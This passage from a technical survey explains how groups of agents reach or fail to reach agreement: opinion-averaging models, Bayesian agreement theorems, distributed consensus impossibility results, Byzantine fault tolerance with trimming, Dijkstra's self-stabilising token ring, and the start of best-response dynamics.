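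The limit can be found from a weighted sum of opinions that averaging leaves unchanged. The influence weights $s = (s_1, s_2)$ sum to 1 and satisfy $sW = s$, so $s$ is a left eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue 1. Then $s\,x(t+1) = sWx(t) = s\,x(t)$, and the weighted sum stays the same in every round. When everyone holds the same value, the weighted sum equals that value, so the value must be $s\,x(0)$. In the example, $s = (1/3, 2/3)$. Agent 2 has twice as much influence because it gives agent 1 only half as much weight as agent 1 gives it. The group settles on $\frac13\cdot 1+\frac23\cdot 0 = \frac13$.

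The speed comes from the other eigenvalues. Certain patterns of opinion keep their shape from round to round and are only multiplied by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. One such pattern is (1, 1), full agreement, with eigenvalue 1. In the example the other is (2, −1), which each round multiplies by 1/4. The start (1, 0) is a third of each pattern, so

$$x(t) = \tfrac13\,(1,1) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac14\right)^t(2,-1).$$

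The first part is the consensus, and the second is the disagreement that remains. In larger groups, several patterns of disagreement fade at different rates, and the slowest matters most in the long run. Its rate is the second-largest modulus, or distance from zero, among the eigenvalues. For the copying pair, the second eigenvalue is −1, so the disagreement changes sign every round and never fades. If agent 1 kept a tenth of the weight for its own opinion, the eigenvalue would be −0.9. The opinions would still cross over every round, but the gap between them would shrink by 10% each time.

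A group can reach consensus even if some agents influence nobody else. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that when every agent gives its own opinion some weight, the group always converges, and it reaches consensus from every set of starting opinions exactly when at least one agent's opinion can reach all the others. According to Gilardoni and Clayton, in *On Reaching a Consensus*, experts who average the logarithms of their probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves reach consensus under essentially the same conditions.

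### When the network changes

Moving agents gain and lose neighbours. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, studied particles that all move at the same speed in a plane. In each round, every particle turns to the average heading of itself and all others within a fixed radius. All headings converge to a single value if time can be divided into consecutive intervals of bounded length such that the links that appear during each interval, taken together, connect the whole group. The network need not be connected in any single round.

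Control theorists usually look for a ranking function made of squared differences. Jadbabaie and colleagues found by computation that no single function of that kind works for all connected networks of ten agents. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions does work, because it cannot grow on any network. *Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) recounts that Tsitsiklis had already used this gap in early work on changing networks. Moreau (2005) gave a general condition for agreement when links carry opinions in only one direction. In its usual form, the condition requires that every time window of some fixed length contain enough links for at least one agent's opinion to reach all the others, and that no weight in use become arbitrarily small.

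Delayed messages made the pumps oscillate, but they do less harm here. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018) note in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* that this result still holds when messages are delayed. An averaging agent moves only part of the way toward what it hears, so it does not overshoot as the pumps did.

The fixed window matters when links run one way. *Consensus in Multiagent Systems under communication failure* (2024) gives an example in which a group fails to agree only because the gaps between contacts grow, even though they grow only logarithmically with the number of contacts so far. This can happen when a courier alternates between two camps whose opinions start at 0 and 1. During a stay, the courier moves halfway to its host's opinion each round, and just before it leaves, the host moves halfway to the courier's. If the $n$th stay lasts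 at least $2 + 2\log_2 n$ rounds, the courier ends it within $1/(4n^2)$ of its host, so the host moves by at most half of that. Over infinitely many stays, the two camps together move by at most $\pi^2/48$, or about 0.21. They therefore stay at least 0.79 apart forever, while the courier's opinion swings between them.

If the camps listened to the courier throughout each stay, this could not happen. Proskurnikov and Tempo present a theorem for groups in which listening is always mutual and every agent gives at least a fixed minimum weight to its own opinion and to each opinion it listens to. Such a group always converges, and any two agents that interact infinitely often end with the same opinion, however long the gaps between their contacts. The theorem settles whether headings still converge if the group may be disconnected for longer and longer periods, a question Jadbabaie and colleagues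 had left open.

Agreement can be slow even when it is certain. *Degree Fluctuations and the Convergence Time of Consensus Algorithms* (2011) considers two-way networks that keep reconnecting within a fixed number of rounds. If each agent always has the same number of neighbours, the time to near-agreement grows roughly as the cube of the group's size. If agents can swap their numbers of neighbours, it can grow exponentially.

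The conditions for agreement also depend on which value the group should reach. *Average Consensus on Arbitrary Strongly Connected Digraphs with Time-Varying Topologies* (2013) shows that reaching the exact average of the first opinions requires a network in which every agent's opinion can reach every other agent over each window. This is because an opinion that reaches nobody cannot count toward the average. Agreement is easier when agents adopt the highest value they hear. *Finite-time and Asymptotic Convergence of Distributed Averaging and Maximizing Algorithms* (2012) proves that such agents can agree in finite time even when there is no limit on the time between contacts. In the courier's group, everyone would hold 1 as soon as the courier had carried it from one camp to the other.

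### Why some groups stay divided

The psychologist Robert Abelson found these results too strong to be realistic, because real communities often stay split. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" for such a model to produce lasting division. Later models produce it in several ways, each of which changes one part of the averaging rule.

A stubborn agent gives all its weight to its own opinion. If only one agent is stubborn and its opinion reaches everybody, the others end up adopting it. Two stubborn agents with different opinions make consensus impossible, but the other agents' opinions still settle. A third agent that gives equal weight to itself and each of the two ends up halfway between them. In the simulation by Acemoglu and colleagues, the middle agents' opinions never stopped fluctuating, because these agents met one neighbour at a time at random instead of hearing both in every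 round.

Friedkin and Johnsen allow agents to be partly stubborn. Each agent $i$ has a susceptibility $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and a fixed prejudice $u_i$, usually its first opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,u_i.$$

If every $\lambda_i$ is below 1, each round leaves at most a fraction $\max_i \lambda_i$ of the distance to the final state, so the group converges quickly, but usually not to a consensus. The two agents in the table, with prejudices 1 and 0 and susceptibility 1/2, settle on 5/7 and 1/7. With susceptibility 0.9 they settle on 13/31 and 9/31, so they stay about 0.13 apart even though their prejudices get only a tenth of the weight. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* reports that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported this model. For language models, however, experimenters have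 to measure the update rule anew.

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, agents ignore opinions too far from their own and average the rest equally. Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and ignore any opinion more than 0.2 away. At first the agents form a connected chain. But the agents at the ends have neighbours on only one side, so they move inward, and the agents next to them follow. After five rounds these agents have pulled the middle two more than 0.2 apart, and the chain breaks. After six rounds, three agents hold 0.334 and three hold 0.666, and no agent moves again.

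Any group of this kind settles if all its agents have the same tolerance. Listening is then mutual, since two agents whose opinions are within that tolerance each hear the other. With $n$ agents, every nonzero weight is at least $1/n$. The theorem on mutual listening therefore applies, and it implies that the agents end up in clusters that agree internally and are too far apart to hear one another. If tolerances differ, an open-minded agent may listen to a narrow-minded one that ignores it, and the theorem no longer applies.

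Altafini's model allows negative weights, so that an agent can move away from those it distrusts. Opinions now run from −1 (against) to 1 (for), and the sizes of each agent's weights sum to 1, ignoring signs. Suppose the two agents in the table distrust each other:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reversing the sign of agent 2's opinion turns this back into the original example, so from (1, 0) the agents approach 1/3 and −1/3. The gap between opinions can now grow. If both agents start at 1, they move to (0, 0.5), then to (−0.25, 0.375), and approach −1/3 and 1/3. Larger groups polarise in the same way if they consist of two camps whose members trust their own camp and distrust the other. Three agents that all distrust one another cannot form two such camps. If each gives itself a weight of 1/3 and each of the others −1/3, all three opinions approach 0 from any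 starting values.

### When an averaging crowd is right

When agents reach consensus by averaging, the result is a weighted average of their first opinions, so its accuracy depends on the weights. Golub and Jackson show that if each agent starts with the truth plus an independent error that averages zero, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential agent's weight shrinks to zero.

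The reason is clearest when every first opinion has the same variance $\sigma^2$. The consensus then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2$. Because the influences sum to 1, this variance lies between $\sigma^2 s_{\max}^2$ and $\sigma^2 s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest influence. It therefore goes to zero exactly when $s_{\max}$ does. If 100 agents have equal influence, the variance of the consensus is a hundredth of the variance of one agent's first opinion.

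When listening is mutual and every agent divides its attention equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to. In French's model, for example, three people in a line who also count their own opinions have influences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The consensus of such a group fails to approach the truth as the group grows only if one agent keeps a fixed share of all the links.

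With unequal weights, a leader can have a great deal of influence even if each follower gives the leader little weight. Suppose every follower gives the leader a weight of 0.1 and keeps 0.9, and the leader keeps 0.9 and spreads 0.1 over all the followers. By Golub and Jackson's formula, the leader has an influence of 1/2 whether there are ten followers or a million, so the crowd's typical error is always at least half that of the leader alone. If the followers cut the weight they give the leader to 0.01, the leader's influence falls to 1/11 but still doesn't shrink as the crowd grows.

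An agent's influence also depends on who listens to it indirectly. In a second example, agents stand in a line. Each gives 3/4 of its weight to the agent in front and 1/4 to the one behind, and the agents at the two ends keep the weight they would have given to the missing neighbor. The second agent is the only other agent that listens directly to the first, but in a long line the first has about 2/3 of all the influence, because each agent listens mostly to the one in front and so passes the first agent's opinion down the line.

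A group that agrees quickly isn't more likely to be right. If everybody copies one agent, they agree after one round and share all of that agent's error. If each agent instead gives 99.9% of the weight to its own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the whole group, their opinions approach the plain average of all initial opinions, which is accurate in a large crowd. But the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is then 0.999, so it takes about 6,900 rounds to reduce the disagreement to a thousandth of its initial size.

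The condition also depends on two assumptions about how the agents start. The first is that their errors are independent. If a thousand thermometers from the same faulty batch all read two degrees too high, their average will also be two degrees too high. The second is that every agent starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* drops this assumption. Its 2016 draft shows that agents who begin with no opinion can pass on the view of the nearest informed agent in the network. An informed agent surrounded by many uninformed ones can therefore gain large influence, and a network that meets Golub and Jackson's condition may use only a fraction of the available information.

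### Agents that treat opinions as evidence

Averaging agents can hear the same information through several neighbours and count it each time. Bayesian agents instead work out what the others must have seen to hold their opinions, so two of them can agree without having reached a fixed point. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Averaging would leave both at 90%. But when Abigail announces her 90%, Benjamin learns that she saw heads too. She may have seen the other flip, so his probability rises to about 94%.

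Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two such agents must hold the same probabilities under two main assumptions, even if they have seen quite different things. The first is that they have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private information. The second is that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

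The proof starts from the set of states of the world that common knowledge leaves open. Agent 1's information divides this set into parts, and agent 1 knows which part contains the true state. Since agent 1's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number $q_1$ in every part. The event therefore has probability $q_1$ in the whole set. The same argument with agent 2's parts gives $q_2$ for the same set, so $q_1 = q_2$.

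Two agents can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the event happens in a and d. Agent 1 learns only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and so assigns the event a probability of 1/2 either way. Agent 2 learns only whether the state is d, and assigns 1 if it is and 1/3 if it isn't. Suppose the true state is a. Agent 1 then knows that agent 2 assigns 1/3, and agent 2 knows that agent 1 assigns 1/2. But agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 knows agent 2's probability, because agent 2 cannot rule out c, and in c agent 1 would not know whether agent 2 assigned 1/3 or 1.

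The agents can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities. When agent 2 announces 1/3, both can rule out d. In state c, agent 1 would now be certain that the event will not happen and would say 0. Agent 1 instead repeats its earlier answer of 1/2, so agent 2 rules out c as well and changes its own answer to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange ends in agreement after finitely many steps if each agent's information can take only finitely many forms. Each announcement rules out some of the states still possible given earlier announcements, unless the agent would have said the same thing in all of them. Because their information takes finitely many forms, the agents can rule out states only finitely many times. After that, each agent's probability is the same in every remaining state, so both probabilities are common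 knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

Two agents may repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of steps and then suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two perfectly rational agents, unless one of them expresses certainty and the other fails to agree at once. In one of their examples, the agents take turns and say 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. A program that stopped the discussion once an agreement had held for four turns would have returned 1/4 instead of 3/4. The agents can tell when they have finished because they know which states are still possible, but someone who reads only the transcript cannot.

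Both of Aumann's assumptions are demanding. Suppose two agents assign the same event priors of 0.2 and 0.8 and have no further evidence. They can announce these numbers forever, and neither will have a reason to change its estimate. Aumann accepted that people who respect one another's opinions do disagree "heartily". This might count against the common prior, but he pointed out that such people may also suspect each other of biased reasoning. Common knowledge is hard to achieve too, since no number of confirmations creates it if any message may get lost.

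Even when the assumptions hold, the agreed probability can differ from the one the pooled evidence supports. Abigail and Benjamin agree on 94%, but telling each other which flip they saw would have moved them to 99% if the flips were different and left them at 90% if they were the same. In a starker example from the review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider the probability that the two numbers match. Whatever they roll, both say 1/6, so they agree from the start and their announcements carry no information. If both rolled a six, pooling their evidence would have made them certain of a match.

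Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the probabilities in the problem are drawn at random, then with probability 1 each announcement reveals everything the agent knows, and the agents reach the pooled answer in one step. In the dice example, if the six sides have slightly different chances, between 16.4% and 17.0%, the probability Alice announces reveals which number she rolled. But this works only if she announces it precisely. If she rounds to the nearest whole percent, five of the six possible announcements become 17%, and Bob can't tell those five apart.

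## Proofs about joint decisions: late messages and faulty agents

Agents that average their numbers can keep adjusting them forever, but some groups have to make a decision that no member can reverse. For example, machines that hold copies of a bank's records must either all record a transfer or all discard it, and a machine that has paid out the money cannot take it back in the next round.

In the consensus problem, each agent starts with a value, exchanges messages with the others, and makes one final decision. A protocol must guarantee that all working agents decide (termination), that they decide on the same value (agreement), and that this value is admissible (validity). Validity here means at least that if all agents start with the same value, they decide on that value.

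Any two of these conditions are easy to meet without the third. Agents that always decide 0 satisfy agreement and termination. Agents that each decide on their own starting value satisfy validity and termination, and agents that never decide satisfy agreement and validity. Meeting all three is difficult only when a message or an agent may fail. Otherwise, each agent can send its value to all the others, wait for all their values, and apply the same rule as the others, such as a majority vote.

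### Two generals

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse a well-known puzzle about unreliable messages. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too, and if no message arrives, neither attacks.

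General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know whether it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some protocol sometimes led both generals to attack and never let one attack alone. Take the joint attack that needed the fewest delivered messages, and suppose the enemy had instead captured the last messenger to get through and every later one. The sender of that last message would not have noticed any difference before attacking, so he would still have attacked. The other general must then have attacked too, without the message. That would be a joint attack with one fewer message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The smallest number cannot be zero either, because neither general attacks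 when no messages arrive. The generals therefore never attack, even when every messenger gets through.

Halpern and Moses prove that generals who attack only together must have common knowledge of the attack, meaning that each knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level. When general A's order arrives, general B knows the plan. When B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not yet know that A knows this. More generally, if any message may get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages arriving. Two agents with a shared clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they cannot gain common knowledge of a plan by exchanging messages that may get lost.

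Even a channel that never loses messages can cause this problem if its delay is uncertain. Suppose each message arrives either at once or after exactly one minute, and A sends B a message at noon. A can be sure that B has it only at 12:01. B can't tell whether the message was delayed, so B must wait a minute after receiving it to be sure that A knows it arrived. That minute may not end until 12:02, so A must wait until then to be sure that B knows this. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another minute, so the agents never reach common knowledge, which requires every level. If the message includes the time it was sent and both agents have the same exact clock, they have common knowledge at 12:01.

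Real systems coordinate by meeting weaker requirements than guaranteed simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses point out that it is often enough for agents to act within a short interval of each other, or for there to be a high probability that both act. For example, A could send ten messengers and attack whether or not any arrive, while B attacks if at least one does. If the enemy captures each messenger independently with probability 1/2, A attacks alone with probability 1/1024.

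### One agent that may crash

Suppose every message arrives exactly once but may take any length of time, and at most one agent may crash, meaning that it stops acting without notice. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus under these conditions.

Their proof assumes that such a protocol exists and constructs a run in which nobody ever decides. The joint state includes the messages still in transit. It is undecided if the group could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on the order of events, and bound for 0 (or for 1) if only that decision remains possible.

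The proof begins by showing that some starting state is undecided. With three agents, the starts 000, 001, 011 and 111 form a sequence in which each differs from the next in one agent's value. By validity, 000 is bound for 0 and 111 for 1. If no start were undecided, the outcome would have to switch between two neighbouring starts, for example from 0 at 001 to 1 at 011. These differ only in agent 2's value. If agent 2 crashes before doing anything, the other two must still decide, and they can't tell the two starts apart, so they reach the same decision from both. Then either 001 can lead to 1 or 011 can lead to 0, which contradicts the assumption that both were bound.

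The next step shows that no single message has to settle the outcome. If the group is undecided and a message $m$ is waiting for agent P, then P can receive $m$, perhaps after some other steps, and the group can still be undecided afterwards. If this were false, receiving $m$ would always settle the outcome. Both outcomes are still possible, so receiving $m$ would lead to 0 at some moments and to 1 at others. There would then be two joint states, X and Y, such that one step by some agent Q leads from X to Y, and receiving $m$ binds the group to 0 in X and to 1 in Y (or the other way round).

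If Q and P are different agents, their two steps lead to the same joint state in either order. But taking $m$ first binds the group to 0, and taking Q's step first binds it to 1, which is a contradiction.

If Q and P are the same agent, the outcome depends entirely on what P does next. If P pauses in state X, the others can't tell whether it has crashed, so they must eventually decide without it. But P was only slow, so it can still act after they decide. If they decided on 0, P can take the steps that bind the group to 1. If they decided on 1, P can receive $m$ immediately, which binds the group to 0. Either way, the group is bound to a different value from the one it has already decided on. This is a contradiction, so the claim must be true.

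The endless run follows from these two facts. It starts from an undecided state, and the agents take turns repeatedly. At each turn, the agent receives its oldest waiting message, but only after any other steps needed to keep the group undecided. Every agent acts infinitely often and every message arrives, but no agent ever decides. No agent crashes in this run. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow it, because the agents must be able to carry on without any one of them.

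The theorem shows that deterministic agents in a fully asynchronous system cannot be guaranteed to reach a decision if one of them may crash. "Fully asynchronous" means that delays have no upper limit, the agents have no synchronised clocks, and no agent can tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Under these conditions, every protocol for committing database transactions, including the widely used two-phase commit, has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", during which one slow agent can keep all the others waiting indefinitely.

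The theorem implies that a group can fail to decide, not that it usually will. The endless run requires unfavourable delays at every stage. A protocol can still satisfy agreement and validity in every run. The theorem also depends on crashes during the run. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if agents can crash only before the start and more than half are alive.

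### Time limits and coin flips

*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways around the theorem: random choices, timing assumptions, detectors that report which agents seem to have crashed, and stronger means of synchronisation than the basic model allows.

A group can assume that any agent that takes longer than some limit to reply has crashed, but if the limit is too short, the group may soon treat all its members as crashed. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), make weaker assumptions. Either delays have an upper limit that nobody knows, or they have a known limit that holds only from some unknown moment onwards. Their protocols satisfy agreement and validity however late messages are, and they terminate once the limit has held long enough for the group to decide.

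The protocols also have to be safe before the limit holds. Agreement is a safety property, so any violation would first occur at a particular moment, and messages could start arriving on time just after it. The protocol would then have failed in a run that the assumptions allow.

More than half the agents must keep working. Suppose four agents had a protocol that tolerated two crashes. Two of them start with 0 and two with 1, and messages between the pairs are very late. As far as each pair can tell, the other has crashed, so one pair decides 0 and the other decides 1.

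*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) dropped determinism instead of adding time limits. In each round of its protocol for three agents, one of which may crash, every agent sends its value to all three, itself included, and waits for two values. If the two are equal, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise, it sends everyone a blank. It then waits for two of these second messages. If both are proposals, it decides on the proposed value. If only one is a proposal, it adopts that value for the next round. If both are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

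Two agents can't propose different values in the same round. An agent proposes a value only after receiving it from two of the three agents, and any two such pairs share a member, which sent everyone the same value. If an agent decides on 1, it has received two proposals of 1. Every other working agent waits for two of the three second messages, so it receives at least one of those proposals and adopts 1. In the next round all working agents start with 1, and any that have not yet decided then decide on 1.

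Coin flips therefore affect only how long the group takes to decide. In each round there is some chance that the coins give everyone the same value, so the group decides with probability 1, even if delays depend on everything that has happened so far, including past coin flips. But if ten agents all flip coins, they get the same result with probability only 1/512, and Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group. That number stays constant if the number of agents that may crash grows no faster than the square root of the group's size.

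### Why one liar needs three honest agents

A crashed agent only falls silent, but a Byzantine agent can tell one agent one thing and another agent something else. Engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one until Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), showed that this is wrong. In general, $N$ agents can tolerate $B$ Byzantine ones only if

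$$N \ge 3B+1.$$

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe a case in which a commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. Any of the three may be a traitor, but all messages arrive on time. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander gave.

Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is the traitor, lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal. But the traitor may instead be the commander, who really did tell lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to obey the order to retreat whatever lieutenant 1 reports. When the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant therefore attacks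 while the other retreats.

The result for larger groups follows from this one. Suppose six agents had a protocol that tolerated two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each playing two of the six roles. A single traitor among the generals would control only two roles, so the other four would agree, and the loyal generals could act on their decision. But no protocol lets three generals tolerate a traitor, so the six-agent protocol cannot exist.

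With four agents, one more exchange of messages is enough. Each of the three lieutenants reports the commander's order to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three versions it has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and one that may be false. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", all three lieutenants have the same three versions and attack. With more traitors, the lieutenants have to repeat the exchange, and any deterministic protocol that guarantees agreement needs at least $B+1$ rounds.

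If messages arrive on time, unforgeable signatures remove the limit, since lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order from the commander. Lamport and colleagues give a protocol for this case that tolerates any number of traitors. But Dwork and colleagues prove that when messages may be late for an unknown period, the group needs $3B+1$ agents to tolerate $B$ traitors, even with signatures.

Late messages matter because an agent cannot wait to hear from every other agent when a traitor may stay silent. If there are four agents and one of them may be a traitor, each can wait for only three, counting itself. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so they share at least one honest agent, which will not support two different values. With three agents, each can wait for only two, and two such pairs may share only the traitor, which can sign one value for one pair and a different value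 for the other.

### Trimming

Agents that hold numbers may need only approximate agreement, with final values that lie within a small tolerance of one another and within the range of the honest agents' starting values. This does not reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other still need more than two thirds of them to be loyal. But Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, describe protocols that reach approximate agreement even in an asynchronous system, where, by the theorem on crashes, exact agreement cannot be guaranteed.

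These protocols use trimming. If up to $B$ agents may be lying, each agent drops the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest values it has and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has the values 0, 10, 12, 13 and 50, and at most one comes from a liar. It drops 0 and 50 and moves to the average of 10, 12 and 13, about 11.7.

The agent doesn't need to know who is lying. With only one liar, if a false report survives trimming, both dropped values are honest, one at or below the false report and the other at or above it. The average therefore stays within the honest range. Trimming can also discard honest reports, since at least one of the 0 and the 50 must be honest.

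A liar can still send different numbers to different agents. If the honest values are 0, 10, 12 and 13, and the liar reports 50 to one agent and 0 to another, the first agent moves to 11.7, as before. The second has 0, 0, 10, 12 and 13, drops one 0 and the 13, and moves to about 7.3. No lie can move an agent outside the range from 7.3 to 11.7, so the gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 13 to at most about 4.3 in one round.

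In general, each agent averages $N-2B$ surviving values. By changing their reports, the liars can replace at most $B$ of these, and can shift each by no more than the present gap. If all agents hear one another and act at once, each round therefore multiplies the gap by at most

$$\frac{B}{N-2B},$$

which is below 1 only if $N$ is greater than $3B$. With three agents and one liar, the factor is 1. The liar can repeat each honest agent's own value back to it, and neither will ever move.

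The agents can also use the formula to decide when to stop. With five agents and one liar, the gap falls to a third or less of its previous size each round. If all honest values start between 0 and 50, four rounds reduce the gap to at most $50/3^4$, or about 0.6. The agents can calculate this in advance, so they know when they are within 1 of each other without working out who was honest.

If some agents can't hear others, $3B+1$ agents may not be enough. For example, suppose ten agents are split into two groups of five, with everyone in one group at 0 and everyone in the other at 1. Each agent hears everyone in its own group and one agent from the other. Plain averaging would bring the two groups together. But if every agent guards against one liar, it drops the single report from the other group as an extreme value, and the groups stay at 0 and 1 forever, even if all ten agents are honest.

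*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for agreement in such networks. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, who test trimming on LLM agents, state it in terms of four sets. Put at most $B$ agents into a set $F$ and divide all the others among $L$, $C$ and $R$, where $C$ may be empty but $L$ and $R$ may not. However this is done, at least one of the following must hold:

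- some agent in $L$ hears at least $B+1$ agents from $C$ and $R$ combined;
- some agent in $R$ hears at least $B+1$ agents from $L$ and $C$ combined.

Trimming can fail without this condition. Suppose that neither alternative holds for some division and that the agents in $F$ are liars. Agents in $L$ start at 0, those in $R$ at 1 and those in $C$ in between. The liars report numbers below 0 to $L$ and above 1 to $R$. An agent in $L$ hears at most $B$ honest values above 0 and at most $B$ lies below it, so it trims them all and stays at 0. Agents in $R$ likewise stay at 1, so the two groups never agree. Checking the condition is laborious in large networks, because there are up to $4^N$ ways to divide $N$ agents among four sets.

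### Recovering from a corrupted state

The protocols so far assume that honest agents start correctly and that their memory stays intact. Dijkstra's *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974) drops these assumptions. It requires the group to be self-stabilising, which means that even if a power failure scrambles all the agents' memories, the group must return to legal behaviour after finitely many steps and then keep to it.

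His first example is a token ring, in which a token is permission to act. In a ring of four machines, numbered 0 to 3, each machine stores a value from 0 to 3 and can read the value of the machine on its left. Machine 0's left neighbour is machine 3. Machine 0 has a token if its value equals its left neighbour's, and it moves by adding 1 to its own value, wrapping from 3 to 0. Any other machine has a token if its value differs from its left neighbour's, and it moves by copying that value. Machines move one at a time, in any order.

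Suppose a fault leaves the ring with three tokens:

| Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a token | Next to move |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

From the fourth row on, a single token travels round the ring.

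The ring always has at least one token, because if machines 1, 2 and 3 have none, all four numbers are equal, and so machine 0 has one. The number of tokens never rises, because a machine that moves loses its token and can create one only at its right-hand neighbour. So once the ring has exactly one token, it always will.

We still have to show that the ring reaches a state with only one token. Moves by machines 1, 2 and 3 either remove tokens or pass them to the right, so they can't continue indefinitely without a move by machine 0. Machine 0 therefore keeps moving and steps through all four numbers. The other three machines hold at most three different numbers and can only copy, so machine 0 must eventually hold a number that none of them has. It can't move again until machine 3 holds that number too, which happens only after machines 1, 2 and 3 have copied it in turn. All four machines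 then hold the same number, and only machine 0 has a token. The same argument works for a ring of any size if there are at least as many possible numbers as machines.

The machines can't detect when the ring has recovered. In the first and fourth rows of the table, machine 1 holds 0 and reads 2 on its left, but there are three tokens in the first row and only one in the fourth.

Self-stabilisation also doesn't protect against a permanent crash. If machine 2 stops for good, the token never gets past it. A consensus protocol with enough working agents would survive that crash, but its decisions are final, so it could not correct a wrong decision that a memory fault had written into an agent's record.

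## Proofs about plans: when mutual adjustment stops

In a consensus protocol, a designer writes every agent's rule, but agents with their own goals may change their plans whenever a better one appears. In the simplest model of this, which economists call best-response dynamics, agents take turns switching to whichever plan serves them best given what the others are currently doing. The process stops only at an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its plan alone.

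Some games have no outcome at which mutual adjustment can stop. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the losing agent can win by switching. If both show heads, agent 2 switches to tails. Agent 1 then switches to tails, agent 2 goes back to heads, agent 1 follows, and both show heads again. The fix for the corridor robots does not work here, because these agents already take turns and see each other's latest move.

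The game does have an equilibrium if agents may choose the probability of each action. When both toss fair coins, each wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing its own odds. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one such mixed equilibrium. His theorem does not establish whether agents who keep adjusting to one another will ever reach one.

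### Three agents and two roads

Suppose three agents each choose between routes A and B, and each agent's delay equals the number of agents on its route. All three start on A, where the delay is 3. Each sees that B is empty and that moving there alone would cut its delay to 1. If they all move together, the delay on B is 3, they see that A is empty, and they go on switching forever.

If they move in turn, the first agent goes to B, where its cost is 1. The other two now each have a cost of 2 on A. Either one would still have a cost of 2 if it moved to B, so both stay, and the group has settled after one move.

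Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that agents who move one at a time always stop in games like this, where they choose among shared resources and the cost of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. His proof uses a ranking function now known as the potential. If $n_r$ agents use route $r$, and $c_r(k)$ is what each pays when $k$ agents use it, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_r \bigl(c_r(1) + c_r(2) + \dots + c_r(n_r)\bigr).$$

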